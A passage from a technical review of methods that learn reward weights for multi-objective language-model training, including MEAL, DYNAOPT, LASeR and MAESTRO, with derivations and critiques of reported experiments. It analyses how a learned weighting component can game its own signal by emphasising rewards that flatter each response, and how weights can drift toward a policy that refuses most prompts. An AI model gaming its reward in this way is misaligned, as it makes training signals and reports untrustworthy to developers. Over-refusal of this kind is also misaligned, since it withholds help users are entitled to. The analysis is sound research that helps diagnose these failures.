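The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. A network learns to predict these weights from the prompt, and the policy then trains with the network's predictions. The conversion assumes that an answer's highest scores show which objectives mattered for that prompt. But an answer may score highly on an objective because that objective is easy, or because its reward model gives high scores to every answer.

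Liu and colleagues support PRO with a theorem that compares its weights with fixed ones. As printed, the theorem gives a lower bound on each policy's shortfall from the optimum, and PRO's bound shrinks as the training data grows. The shortfall can stay large while its lower bound shrinks, so the theorem doesn't establish that PRO is better.

### How MEAL works

PRO's network stays the same whatever the policy does. MEAL, which comes from the same research group, updates the network as the policy changes. Each round has five steps:

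1. The weight network, a small embedding model with extra layers on top, maps the prompt to weights, w = f_ψ(x).
2. A projection g_φ, another small network, turns the weights into a vector. MEAL adds it to the policy's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the output layer calculates a score for every possible next token.
3. The policy answers the prompt, the reward models score the answer, and MEAL keeps the top 70 per cent of answers.
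4. With the weight network frozen, the policy trains to reproduce the kept answers.
5. With the policy frozen, the weight network trains on the same loss, plus a term that pulls its weights towards weights derived from the reward scores.

The inner loss is the negative log-probability of the kept answers:

L_inner(θ, ψ) = average of [−Σ_j log π_θ(y_j | earlier tokens, x, f_ψ(x))]

where y_j is the token at position j. The extra term compares the network's weights with reference weights w̃, which come from PRO's formula:

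L_sup(ψ) = average of KL(w̃ ‖ f_ψ(x))

PRO applies the formula to answers that people preferred, whereas MEAL applies it to the policy's own answers. The two updates are

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η_θ · ∇_θ L_inner(θ_{t−1}, ψ_{t−1})

ψ_t = ψ_{t−1} − η_ψ · [∇_ψ L_inner(θ_t, ψ_{t−1}) + λ · ∇_ψ L_sup(ψ_{t−1})]

Xu and colleagues set λ and τ to 0.5. The weight network's learning rate is 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the policy's, which helps the policy keep up with changes in the weights.

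Formally, θ includes the whole language model and the projection. Xu and colleagues first pre-train the two networks separately, then freeze the language model for the joint phase. Only the projection part of the policy updates during this phase, so the two levels adapt to each other through a small map from weights to a vector. The frozen language model limits how far the policy can move, even without a KL penalty.

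| System | What the policy takes as input | How the policy trains | Where the training weights come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiC | Target scores in the prompt | Imitation of scored and filtered answers | A rule that sets high target scores |
| MOC | Weights in the prompt | PPO | A fixed set of weight vectors |
| *Which Preferences to Train On?* | Weights in the prompt | PPO | A distribution that moves towards low-scoring weights |
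| PRO, conditioned version | Weights in the prompt | Imitation | A network trained beforehand |
| MEAL | A vector added to the last hidden state | Imitation of the top 70 per cent | A network trained alongside the policy |

### What the added vector can change

MEAL's equations imply a limit that Xu and colleagues do not discuss. The output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, so the added vector changes the token scores by

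W · g_φ(w)

This expression doesn't depend on the position in the answer, so the weights raise or lower a given token's score by the same amount at every position. The weights affect the earlier layers only through the words that the policy has already written.

A constant shift in token scores changes the probabilities most where the model is uncertain about the next token. Suppose the weights add 2 to the score of "Sorry" and leave the other scores unchanged. If "Sorry" had a probability of 0.2 as the first word, its probability rises to 0.65. If it had a probability of 0.0001 halfway through a sentence, its probability rises only to 0.0007. The shift can therefore turn an answer into a refusal by changing the opening, because the model generates the rest of the response from there.

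Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found this pattern in a related experiment. They trained a single vector, added at the last layer, to improve a model at mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word, and adding "To" to each prompt achieved about three quarters of the vector's gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector closed much less of the gap. When that model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which is the same at every position, also disturbed later steps.

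MEAL's vector is more flexible because it varies with w. But when a user supplies the weights, every prompt gets the same vector. Weights written into the prompt can affect every layer, and the model can interpret them in context. *Which Preferences to Train On?* changed the objectives named in the prompt to a pair that the model had not trained on, and the model's answers still covered most of a front. MEAL has no comparable way to describe a new objective. Unlike weights in a prompt, though, its vector doesn't compete with a long conversation for the model's attention.

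### The gradient that reaches the weight network

In step 5, the gradient travels from the token scores through the added vector to the weights, and from there into the weight network. With respect to the added vector, the gradient of the loss on one kept answer is

Σ_j Wᵀ(p_j − e_j)

Here p_j lists the policy's probability for every token at position j, and e_j has a 1 for the token that appeared and 0 elsewhere. The update changes the weights so that the vector favours tokens that appeared more often than the policy predicted. The expression contains no reward, and rewards influence the weight network only through MEAL's selection of which answers to keep and through the KL term.

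The update also treats the policy's parameters as fixed, although the policy would adapt to new weights. For a fully trained policy, and with the answers held fixed, this omission does no harm. The full derivative of the outer objective is

∂L_inner/∂ψ + (dθ*/dψ)ᵀ · ∇_θ L_inner + λ · ∇_ψ L_sup

The middle term is the indirect effect through the policy. It vanishes at an exact inner optimum, where ∇_θ L_inner is zero. This is the envelope theorem, and it applies to MEAL because the outer objective contains the same loss that the policy minimises.

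The problem is then no longer truly bi-level. When the answers are fixed, L_sup does not depend on θ, so minimising over the policy and then over the weight network is the same as minimising one combined loss over both. MEAL's alternating updates are an ordinary way to do that.

When the policy is only partly trained, the direct gradient differs from the full gradient. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) proves that this error is at most proportional to the distance between the current inner parameters and the optimal ones. In the earlier one-parameter example, the loss is 2θ² − wθ and training ends at θ* = w/4. At w = 1, the full derivative with respect to w is −0.25. The direct derivative is −θ, which is correct at the end of training, where θ = 0.25, but is only −0.125 at θ = 0.125. MEAL updates the weight network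 after each policy step, without waiting for the policy to converge, so its gradient has this error throughout training. Following the direct gradient still reduces the combined loss, but the gradient doesn't measure how good the weights would be after full training.

The envelope argument fails if the outer learner uses a separate standard, such as human judgement. Ablin and colleagues point out that the direct gradient then misses part of the true gradient, even when inner training is complete. The exception is a policy so flexible that one set of parameters is optimal for every w, since its parameters don't need to change when w does.

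MEAL's gradient also leaves out the weights' effect on which answers the policy writes, and therefore on the data in the loss. Chakraborty and colleagues built PARL around this dependence. If MEAL kept every answer and sampled them afresh from the current policy, the direct gradient would average zero, because the average gradient of a policy's log-probability over its own answers is zero. The inner loss would then equal the policy's entropy, and a gradient that included the omitted effect would push the weights towards values that make answers predictable. A stock refusal is very predictable, so leaving this effect out may be an advantage.

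What MEAL learns from its own fresh answers therefore depends on the filter. For a fixed filter, the average of ∇ log π over kept answers equals the gradient of the log-probability that an answer passes, so the first update after sampling works like a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. This approximation gets worse as training reuses the same answers, and MEAL's reduced sampling temperature also breaks the exact equality. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes training on filtered answers as a form of reward-weighted fine-tuning and attributes its stability to the absence of negative examples. With a pass-or-fail filter, an answer that barely passes counts as much as the best one.

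### Do easy weights lower the standard?

Xu and colleagues write that the inner gradient favours weights that are "easy" for the current policy to interpret and use. The weight network still can't directly improve its loss by producing less demanding weights, because MEAL selects the answers before the update, and the update only makes those answers more likely. But a refusal passes the filter if it ranks above the bottom 30 per cent, and Xu and colleagues do not specify how they combine the rewards into a ranking.

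A more serious problem is that the inner loss doesn't tie each weight to its objective. Suppose we swap the weight network's two outputs, "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", and swap the projection's inputs to match. Every answer keeps the same probability, so L_inner doesn't change. For the inner loss, the weights are just a short code that carries information from the prompt to the token scores. Only pre-training and the KL term connect each number to its objective.

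The KL term is a weak standard because its reference weights come from the policy's own answers. The weights that minimise it for any prompt are the average of that prompt's reference weights. That average describes how the current answers score, which may differ from how good answers would score.

In the three-response example with τ = 0.5, the reference weight on helpfulness is 0.88 for response A (the dangerous instructions), 0.12 for response B (the refusal), and 0.5 for response C (the safe compromise). If the KL term alone moves the weights, MEAL keeps every answer, and the policy follows the exponential formula with β = 0.5, then the weights return to the middle. At w = 0.2, for example, the average reference weight on helpfulness is 0.36, so w rises.

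With β = 0.1, the policy responds more strongly to the weights, and the same term pushes them away from the middle. At w = 0.45, the average reference weight is 0.42, so w falls. This makes refusals more common, which lowers the reference weight again. Eventually w settles near 0.15, where the policy refuses about 92 per cent of the time. MEAL's policy doesn't follow the exponential formula, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but the KL term itself doesn't prevent such a drift. Like worst-case weights, the reference weights shift with each reward's zero point. For example, adding 0.2 to every helpfulness score would raise C's reference weight from 0.5 to 0.60.

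PRO's reference weights are safer in this respect, because human preferences select the answers behind them and the policy can't change those answers.

### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues followed RiC's test procedure with newer models. Qwen3-0.6B summarised Reddit posts, with two rewards for summary quality ("summary" and "deberta") and one for faithfulness to the post. Qwen3-4B answered prompts from the Helpful Assistant dataset, with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. The baselines were RiC, Rewarded Soups, PPO with fixed weights, and PARM, which guides a frozen language model during generation using a reward model that takes the weights as input.

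For each method, Xu and colleagues supplied a range of weights by hand, generated answers to 2,000 test prompts and plotted the average rewards as curves. They don't include a table of scores, so small differences are hard to judge.

On the Reddit task, MEAL and Rewarded Soups performed about equally when the two quality rewards were traded against each other, with Rewarded Soups slightly ahead on "summary" and MEAL on "deberta". When faithfulness was one of the objectives, RiC reached higher faithfulness at one end of its curve but scored much lower on "deberta", while MEAL balanced the objectives better. On the Helpful Assistant task, MEAL had the outermost curve for helpfulness against both harmlessness and humour. RiC scored very well on harmlessness and humour at weights of 0.5 and 0.6, but its curve then turned back, so raising an objective's weight sometimes lowered its score. MEAL's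 scores changed more steadily with the weights.

These curves show how well the policy follows weights chosen by a person. During testing, those weights replace the weight network's output, so the network affects the results only through the answers it helped generate during training. The experiments therefore don't test whether MEAL chooses good weights for a prompt, which is the outer learner's job. Xu and colleagues also don't report a check with held-out reward models, the test in which RiC collapsed.

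Their sample answers are consistent with a constant shift in token scores. Asked whether touring musicians are usually unfaithful, the model opened with "Yes" when all the weight was on helpfulness, and with "That's a common anecdote" when it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it opened with "I'm afraid" and repeated the phrase in the next sentence, where it made little sense. A shift that continues after the opening could produce such repetition, but one example is very weak evidence.

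### Why did reward-derived weights do worse than random ones?

In an ablation, Xu and colleagues replaced the weight network's output during the joint phase with either random weights or weights calculated directly from reward scores. Random weights gave worse trade-offs than MEAL, and the reward-derived weights did worse still. They conclude that static, reward-derived weights are inadequate, although the KL term pulls MEAL's weight network towards such weights.

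Coverage of the weight range could explain part of the result. The test uses weights from the whole range, and random weights expose the projection to more of it than reward-derived weights, which may cluster. But under this explanation, MEAL should perform poorly, because a network that minimises the KL term learns the average reference weights for each prompt, and averages vary less than the values being averaged.

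Alternatively, the KL term may have little influence. Changing λ, which sets its strength, barely changed the curves. Xu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but we would also expect it if the term hardly mattered. The inner loss is summed over as many as 128 tokens, while the KL term adds one number per answer, and the weight network's low learning rate leaves little time for either to change it. The temperature τ did matter for one pair of Reddit rewards, which is puzzling because τ enters the joint phase only through the KL term. It may have acted during pre-training, if the weight network learned from the same kind of reference weights then.

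The MEAL experiments lack a run with the weight network frozen after pre-training, like the frozen run in the MetaAPO experiments. Such a run would show whether MEAL benefits from adapting the weights to the policy or just from having a network that predicts sensible weights.

In PRO, unlike in MEAL's ablation, weights that a network learned from reward scores beat random sampling. With equal weights at test time on the Helpful Assistant task, PRO scored 0.57 for harmlessness and 2.10 for helpfulness, compared with 0.34 and 2.00 for RiC with random sampling. On Reddit summaries, PRO scored 1.46 for quality and −0.19 for faithfulness, compared with RiC's 1.35 and −0.21.

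The two results may be compatible. PRO derives its weights from answers that people preferred, while MEAL's ablation derives them from answers the policy wrote. PRO's tables also test only equal weights, where a narrow range of training weights is not a disadvantage. However, Liu and colleagues report that its curves were usually outermost across other weights too. PRO's advantage over RiC could come from the source of its weights or from the prompt format, because PRO puts weights in the prompt and RiC puts target scores there.

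## Can the weights be learned by trial and error?

An outer learner can also choose objective weights without tracing their effect through the policy. It tries some weights, receives a score for how training went, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring choices. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must divide money between slot machines that have paid well and untested ones whose payouts are unknown. Each option, here a choice of weights, is called an arm.

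Suppose the outer learner draws a choice a with probability p_ψ(a), where ψ stands for its parameters, and then receives a score S. The gradient of its average score is

∇_ψ E[S] = E[S · ∇_ψ log p_ψ(a)]

This is the identity behind REINFORCE, applied to weights instead of words. The formula uses only the score's numerical value, so the score can come from a human judge or a pass-or-fail test, and the formula needs no derivatives of the policy. The disadvantage is noise, because each score measures the outcome of only one choice of weights and also depends on which prompts were sampled. It doesn't give a direction for every weight, as a single hypergradient does.

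### DYNAOPT: one choice for each stage of training

DYNAOPT changes the weights only once per stage. *Dynamic Reward Adjustment in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Counselor Reflection Generation* used it to train T5-base, a small language model, to write counsellor reflections, short replies that restate a client's thoughts and feelings. Three rewards measured reflection quality, fluency and coherence.

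The bandit has four arms. Three of them each raise the weight of one reward and rescale all the weights to sum to one, and the fourth leaves the weights unchanged. After the bandit picks an arm, the policy trains with the resulting weights for a fixed number of steps and then answers a set of validation prompts. The bandit's score is the total improvement in the three average rewards since the previous stage, with every reward counted equally.

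Because this score doesn't depend on the current weights, the bandit can't raise it just by reweighting the rewards. But the score has a form of short-horizon bias, since a stage that makes later progress possible gets no credit for that progress.

DYNAOPT extends *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020), which used a bandit to pick a single reward to train on in each stage. The bandit's score was the average of all the rewards on validation data, rescaled using the 20th and 80th percentiles of recent values. That average can stay high because of earlier training, whichever reward the bandit has just picked, so DYNAOPT's improvement score is easier to interpret.

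Both systems use Exp3, a bandit algorithm for payoffs that may change over time. Exp3 gives each arm a strength and picks arm i with probability p_i, mostly in proportion to strength but with a small guaranteed chance for every arm. After a score S, it multiplies the chosen arm's strength by

exp(γS / (K p_i))

where γ is a small constant and K is the number of arms. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that Exp3 seldom observes an arm that it seldom picks.

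DYNAOPT reuses this formula, with S fixed at 1, to raise the weight of the chosen reward, but dividing by the probability of choosing that reward cancels out the bandit's preferences. Suppose the bandit picks fluency 60 per cent of the time and coherence 10 per cent. Over ten stages, fluency gets about six increases with an exponent of γ/(0.6K), and coherence gets about one with an exponent of γ/(0.1K), so each reward's exponents add up to about 10γ/K. If the code follows the printed formula, DYNAOPT's weights therefore drift at random instead of reflecting what the bandit has learned.

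The table gives the average percentage change from the supervised starting model over five runs. C-DYNAOPT is a version whose bandit also receives the current weights and validation rewards as input.

| Method | Reflection quality | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNAOPT | +7.8 | +7.0 | +5.0 |
| C-DYNAOPT | +6.1 | +8.7 | +5.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | +4.5 | +8.1 | +5.4 |
| DORB | −3.0 | +9.5 | +5.4 |
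| One reward at a time, in rotation | −5.0 | +11.4 | +5.5 |

Combining the rewards clearly worked better here than training on one at a time, which made reflection quality worse. The evidence for learning the weights is weaker. Compared with equal weights, DYNAOPT gained about three points of reflection quality and lost about one point of fluency, which may be a different trade-off rather than a better one. Two counselling experts also rated 100 replies from one run of each model. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated reflection at 32.1 for DYNAOPT and 28.3 for the model with equal weights, a gap about as large as the sampling error.

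### Scoring a choice by the training loss

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad et al., 2024) uses a bandit that chooses more often, selecting one of several reward models for each batch of prompts. The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, predicts the score the bandit will get from choosing each reward model, and adds a bonus where that prediction is uncertain. The prediction is a linear function of the prompts' average internal representation. The selected reward model ranks the policy's own responses, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. The bandit's score is the negative of the training loss.

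As in MetaAPO, the loss measures how readily the policy fits the labels, whether or not the labels are good. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a low loss means the reward model gave clear and consistent rankings. But a reward model that always ranks the longer answer higher is also perfectly consistent, and a policy can learn that rule quickly.

The bandit still did well on outside tests. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy on three reasoning datasets averaged 2.67 points higher than with the combined scores of all reward models, and 1.45 points higher than with the best single one. On open-ended instructions, the bandit-trained model won 73 per cent of comparisons against the combined version and 56 per cent against the best single one. Training was also about twice as fast as with combined scores, because the system runs only one reward model at a time. Using the best single reward model would have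 given nearly half of the accuracy gain without a bandit, but developers usually don't know in advance which one is best.

### How MAESTRO chooses for each response

MAESTRO's Conductor makes a separate choice for every response. It works alongside GRPO as follows:

1. The policy writes five responses to a prompt.
2. For each response, the Conductor reads the policy's last hidden state after the full prompt and response. Its linear layer turns this into five probabilities, one for each reward.
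3. The Conductor draws one reward to emphasise, and this draw sets the weights for that response.
4. GRPO computes the weighted rewards and group-relative advantages, and updates the policy.
5. MAESTRO stores each hidden state, draw and advantage. After every three policy steps, or six on the story-writing dataset SS-GEN, it uses the stored records to update the Conductor.

Zhao and colleagues trained two models, both with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the Conductor has only about 20,000 parameters. They do not give the exact rule that turns an emphasised reward into a set of weights.

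The first of the five rewards checks the response's format. The second, the perplexity reward, is higher when the model's reasoning makes a reference answer more probable. The entropy reward favours responses that the model wrote with more uncertainty about each next word, which encourages variety. The other two are a penalty for excessive length and the score from a general-purpose reward model. MAESTRO scales all five to between 0 and 1 and ranks the perplexity and entropy scores within each group.

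The Conductor's update follows the average over responses of

A_j · ∇_ψ log p_ψ(a_j | h_j) + λ · ∇_ψ H

Here h_j is the hidden state for response j, a_j is the emphasised reward and A_j is the advantage. H is the entropy of the Conductor's probabilities, which is highest when all five are equal, and λ is 0.001. The entropy bonus and a floor of 0.0001 on each probability both discourage the probabilities from concentrating on one reward too early.

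Zhao and colleagues' formula for the advantage divides by the group's standard deviation, but in their settings they list Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, describe as a variant without this division. The examples below include the division, but leaving it out wouldn't change which advantages are positive, negative or zero.

### Why a shared choice gives no signal

Suppose the Conductor instead read only the prompt and drew one reward to emphasise for the whole group. Then ∇ log p_ψ(a | x) would be the same for every response, and the group's contribution to the update would be

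(A₁ + A₂ + … + A_G) · ∇_ψ log p_ψ(a | x) = 0

A group's advantages sum to zero, so the Conductor's total score is zero however good or bad the weights are. In the three-response example, w = 0.5 pushes the policy towards the compromise and w = 0.2 pushes it towards the refusal, but the total is zero in both cases.

If the Conductor also reads the responses, the hidden states differ and the sum may not be exactly zero. But the sum then depends on the differences between hidden states, so it's still a poor guide to whether the shared weights were good. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw weights separately for each response.

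Suppose the draws put all the weight on helpfulness for A (the dangerous instructions) and B (the refusal), and all the weight on harmlessness for C (the safe compromise). The weighted rewards are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the advantages are 0.93, −1.06 and 0.13. The Conductor becomes more likely to emphasise helpfulness for responses like A and less likely to do so for responses like B. It now has a signal, but the signal depends on which reward suits each response. This raises the question of whether the Conductor is scoring itself.

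### The self-scoring problem

Suppose two responses have rewards (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the emphasised reward gets all the weight. There are four combinations of draws.

| Reward emphasised for response 1 | Reward emphasised for response 2 | Weighted rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| First | Second | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 and 0 |
| Second | First | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 |
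| Second | Second | 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

Emphasising the first reward raises response 1's advantage by 0.71, whatever the draw for response 2. By the same argument, response 2 always has a higher advantage when the second reward is emphasised. The update therefore trains the Conductor to emphasise the reward that gives each response the higher advantage. Once it does so for both responses, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

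If the Conductor picks each response's better reward with probability p, the chance of a non-zero advantage is 2p(1 − p). The chance is 0.5 at the start, when p = 0.5, and falls to 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.02 at p = 0.99. The entropy bonus is far too weak to prevent this decline, because at λ = 0.001 it offsets the incentive only when p is indistinguishable from 1.

In larger groups, the incentive can also move the policy in the wrong direction. Raising a response's reward while the others stay the same never lowers its advantage, so its best draw is always the reward on which it scores highest. In the three-response example, this puts C, the sensible compromise, last with an advantage of −1.15, so the policy learns to avoid it.

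Zhao and colleagues consider whether the Conductor might favour rewards on which the policy already does well. They reply, in part, that advantages sum to zero, so the Conductor cannot gain by inflating the whole group's rewards. This rules out the drift to a corner that occurs when an outer learner maximises the weighted reward with shared weights, but it doesn't stop the Conductor from raising one response's reward relative to the others.

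They add that an easy reward, on which every response does equally well, produces advantages of zero, but this holds only if the Conductor emphasises the easy reward for every response. Suppose two responses both score 0.9 on an easy reward and 0.2 on a hard one. If the Conductor draws the easy reward for one and the hard reward for the other, their advantages are 0.71 and −0.71, although the responses are equally good. The Conductor then learns to favour the easy reward, and the policy becomes more likely to produce whichever response was assigned it.

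Separate draws restore the Conductor's signal, but they also remove the protection against easy rewards that a shared draw would have provided. A draw can come out ahead in its group by raising its own response's score, without any response getting better. Another reply, that comparing choices within the group keeps only those that lead to better responses, therefore does not hold.

They also expect the Conductor to avoid noisy rewards, because these would correlate poorly with the policy's improvement. But nothing in the update measures improvement. The advantage compares responses the policy has already written, before it learns from them.

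A deeper problem is that the outer objective, which Zhao and colleagues define as the average advantage, is zero for every group whatever the Conductor does, so its true gradient is also zero. The update is non-zero only because it credits each draw with the advantage of its own response and leaves out the equal loss that the draw causes the others. The Conductor therefore behaves more like a set of players who each try to outscore the rest, and isn't maximising any fixed outer objective.

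These arguments describe the end point that the incentive pushes towards, and a short run may stop well before reaching it. Over the 200 policy steps that Zhao and colleagues plot, the Conductor had time for about 67 updates on most datasets and 33 on SS-GEN. A single linear layer may also be unable to identify which reward suits each response.

The Conductor gave the most weight to perplexity on WebInstruct, a reasoning dataset, and to entropy on SS-GEN. These are sensible choices for the two tasks, and they don't show the simplest form of the problem, in which weight moves towards easy rewards. The easy rewards should be format and length, because their scores can approach 1 for every response, while ranking keeps the average perplexity and entropy scores the same in every group. The responses may have failed the format and length checks often enough that those rewards weren't easy, or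 the rule for setting weights, which the paper doesn't state, may limit the effect.

### How much signal can a group lose?

GRPO loses signal even without a Conductor. With a single pass-or-fail reward, every advantage is zero if a group's responses are all correct or all wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports that as Qwen2.5-7B trained on such a reward, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent, while accuracy levelled off. A Conductor that equalises the weighted rewards would add to this loss of signal.

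Liu and colleagues designed GDPO's separate normalisation to preserve more of the signal. They give the example of three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Every total is 1, so ordinary GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Separate normalisation gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. Liu and colleagues count this as a difference that GDPO preserves, but with equal weights the two sets cancel and the policy still learns nothing from these responses.

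Normalising each reward separately would still help with one of MAESTRO's problems. A reward that is the same for every response would contribute zero, so the Conductor would gain nothing by emphasising an easy reward. It would still have an incentive to score each response on its best reward.

An independent score like DYNAOPT's would remove both incentives, but it arrives much less often. The Conductor gets 75 scores per policy step with the settings Zhao and colleagues list (15 prompts per batch and five responses per prompt). DYNAOPT's bandit gets one score per stage, which is enough to adjust a few shared weights but very little for training a network that sets weights for individual responses.

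### How well did MAESTRO perform?

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven datasets. Three test general reasoning (Natural Reasoning, WebInstruct and GeneralThoughts), two test understanding of other people's beliefs and emotions (ToMBench and EmoBench), one tests story writing (SS-GEN), and one tests multilingual generation (OPUS-Books).

Larger language models judged the answers, Qwen3-235B on five of the datasets and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SS-GEN and OPUS-Books. The judge gave three verdicts each time, and the majority counted. Zhao and colleagues call the results preference percentages and describe pairwise comparisons, but in their printed prompts, the judge is told to give a true-or-false verdict on a single answer. The figures are therefore probably the percentage of answers that passed.

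The baselines used the same five rewards, with either equal weights or random weights drawn for each response.

| Dataset | Qwen: equal | Qwen: random | Qwen: MAESTRO | Llama: equal | Llama: random | Llama: MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 47.2 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 21.3 |
| SS-GEN | 90.6 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 58.9 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
| WebInstruct | 34.9 | 40.1 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
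| ToMBench | 38.3 | 65.3 | 71.9 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| GeneralThoughts | 66.9 | 35.7 | 68.1 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| OPUS-Books | 11.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| EmoBench | 43.0 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 43.8 | 42.2 | 44.5 |

MAESTRO came first in all 14 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck if every method had the same amount of tuning. The size of its advantage is much less certain. With Qwen, its average lead over equal weights is 8.2 points, but more than half of that comes from ToMBench. Its average lead over the better of the two baselines on each dataset is 3.6 points with Qwen and 1.9 with Llama.

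Some of the baseline runs appear to have failed. With Qwen, random weights scored 27 points higher than equal weights on ToMBench but 31 points lower on GeneralThoughts, where they were only 1.7 points above the untrained model. With Llama, equal weights scored 9.9 per cent on Natural Reasoning, the same as the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we can't tell whether these weights reliably fail on these tasks or the runs were unlucky.

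Some of the tests are also small. The EmoBench scores are all consistent with a test of 128 questions. If so, MAESTRO got only six more answers right than equal weights did with Qwen, and one more with Llama.

A single reward did almost as well as MAESTRO, but only on reasoning tasks. Zhao and colleagues also trained models only to be more certain of each next word, the opposite of MAESTRO's entropy reward. Qwen trained this way scored within 0.1 points of MAESTRO on WebInstruct and GeneralThoughts and within 1.2 on Natural Reasoning, but was eight points behind on ToMBench and nearly four behind on SS-GEN.

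Using a judge model as the reward also produced similar results. With Qwen3-32B scoring each response during training, the policy reached 52.5 per cent on Natural Reasoning, 91.9 on SS-GEN and 43.3 on WebInstruct, all within 0.7 points of MAESTRO. This is a good result for MAESTRO, whose rewards don't require a 32-billion-parameter judge. But learning the weights did not clearly improve quality over training directly on something close to the final test.

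Zhao and colleagues conclude that the right balance of rewards differs from prompt to prompt and has to be learned. Their baselines don't test this. The researchers trained on each dataset separately, and the plotted weights soon settled into a stable pattern for each one, so a fixed set of weights for each dataset might have done just as well. They could have checked this by training once more with the Conductor's final average weights held constant.

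### Which parts of the design matter?

Further tests with Qwen3-8B changed one part of MAESTRO at a time. Removing the entropy bonus lowered the score on Natural Reasoning from 53.2 to 48.4, only 1.2 points above equal weights. Scores fell less on SS-GEN (92.5 to 91.7) and WebInstruct (43.5 to 42.5). These results fit the idea that the policy's signal weakens when the Conductor becomes too certain. But a drop of nearly five points is surprising for a bonus as weak as 0.001, and differences between runs could explain some of it.

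The Conductor's score depended on which layer it read. On ToMBench, it scored 71.9 with the last layer, 69.9 with the first and 64.4 with a middle layer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the last layer works best because deeper layers represent the task more fully. But the first layer matched or beat the middle layer on all four datasets tested, and equalled the last layer on OPUS-Books, even though little information from different words can be combined by that point. A detailed understanding of each response may therefore matter less than they suggest.

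The Conductor added little to training time. It lengthened the ToMBench run from 73 to 78 minutes and the WebInstruct run by 4 per cent. On SS-GEN, training took 20 per cent less time with the Conductor, falling from 6 hours 40 minutes to 5 hours 20. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to weights that discouraged long-winded responses. If so, a larger fixed weight on the length reward might have saved time too.

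The way MAESTRO updates the Conductor had the largest effect. Zhao and colleagues compared its delayed updates with a version that trained the Conductor and the policy together.

| Dataset | Delayed updates | Joint updates | Equal fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Reasoning | 53.2 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| ToMBench | 71.9 | 68.5 | 38.3 |
| SS-GEN | 92.5 | 80.7 | 90.6 |

On SS-GEN, the joint version did almost ten points worse than equal weights, so a badly trained outer learner can be worse than none. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to timing, because delayed updates average out short-lived noise. But the joint version also used a different gradient, differentiating the GRPO loss directly with respect to the Conductor's parameters instead of reinforcing draws with high advantages. A third version that reinforced draws after every policy step would be needed to separate the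 effect of the delay from the effect of the gradient.

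## Why does training become unstable when both levels move?

When Zhao and colleagues trained MAESTRO's outer learner and policy jointly, the policy did worse on story writing than one trained with equal fixed weights. Noise may explain this, but training can oscillate even with exact measurements if the outer learner judges its weights by a policy that hasn't finished adapting to them.

### A policy that lags behind its weights

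A model with two moving numbers shows the effect. Let p be the policy's average score on some reward and g the score that the outer learner aims for. Describe the weights by their eventual result, so that w is the score the policy would reach if training finished under the current weights. The right setting is then w = g. At each step, the policy moves a fraction α of the way towards w, and the outer learner moves w by κ times the policy's current shortfall:

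p_new = p + α(w − p)

w_new = w + κ(g − p)

Now measure p and w as distances from g, and look for solutions in which each step multiplies both distances by the same factor s. Substituting gives

s² − (2 − α)s + 1 − α + ακ = 0

s = 1 − α/2 ± ½√(α² − 4ακ)

If κ exceeds α/4, the number under the root is negative and s is complex, so the policy swings back and forth across the goal. The squared size of s is then 1 − α + ακ, so the swings shrink if κ is below 1 and grow if κ is above 1.

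If the outer learner could instead measure the policy after it had finished adapting to the current weights, the shortfall would be g − w, and each update would multiply the error in w by 1 − κ. For any κ below 1, the weights would then approach the right setting without overshooting. So when κ is between α/4 and 1, the weights oscillate only because the outer learner measures the policy before it has finished adapting.

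The table starts both numbers at 0, with a goal of 1 and α = 0.1.

| Policy that the outer learner measures | κ | Highest score | Steps until the score stays within 0.1 of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 0.025 | No overshoot | 77 |
| Unfinished | 0.5 | 1.70 | 87 |
| Finished | 0.5 | No overshoot | 24 |

With κ = 0.5 and a policy that is still adapting, w reaches the right value after two steps. The policy has barely moved by then, so the outer learner keeps raising w until the policy first reaches the goal at step 8. By that time w is 2.82, and the policy overshoots to 1.70. An outer learner 20 times slower settles sooner. In this model, errors shrink fastest when κ = α/4.

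The divergence threshold depends on the order of the updates. If the outer learner measures the policy after its latest step rather than before, oscillation with α = 0.1 still starts at about κ = 0.026, but the swings don't grow until κ reaches 38. Real weights also have limits, which keep the swings from growing forever.

### Feedback that drives weights to a corner

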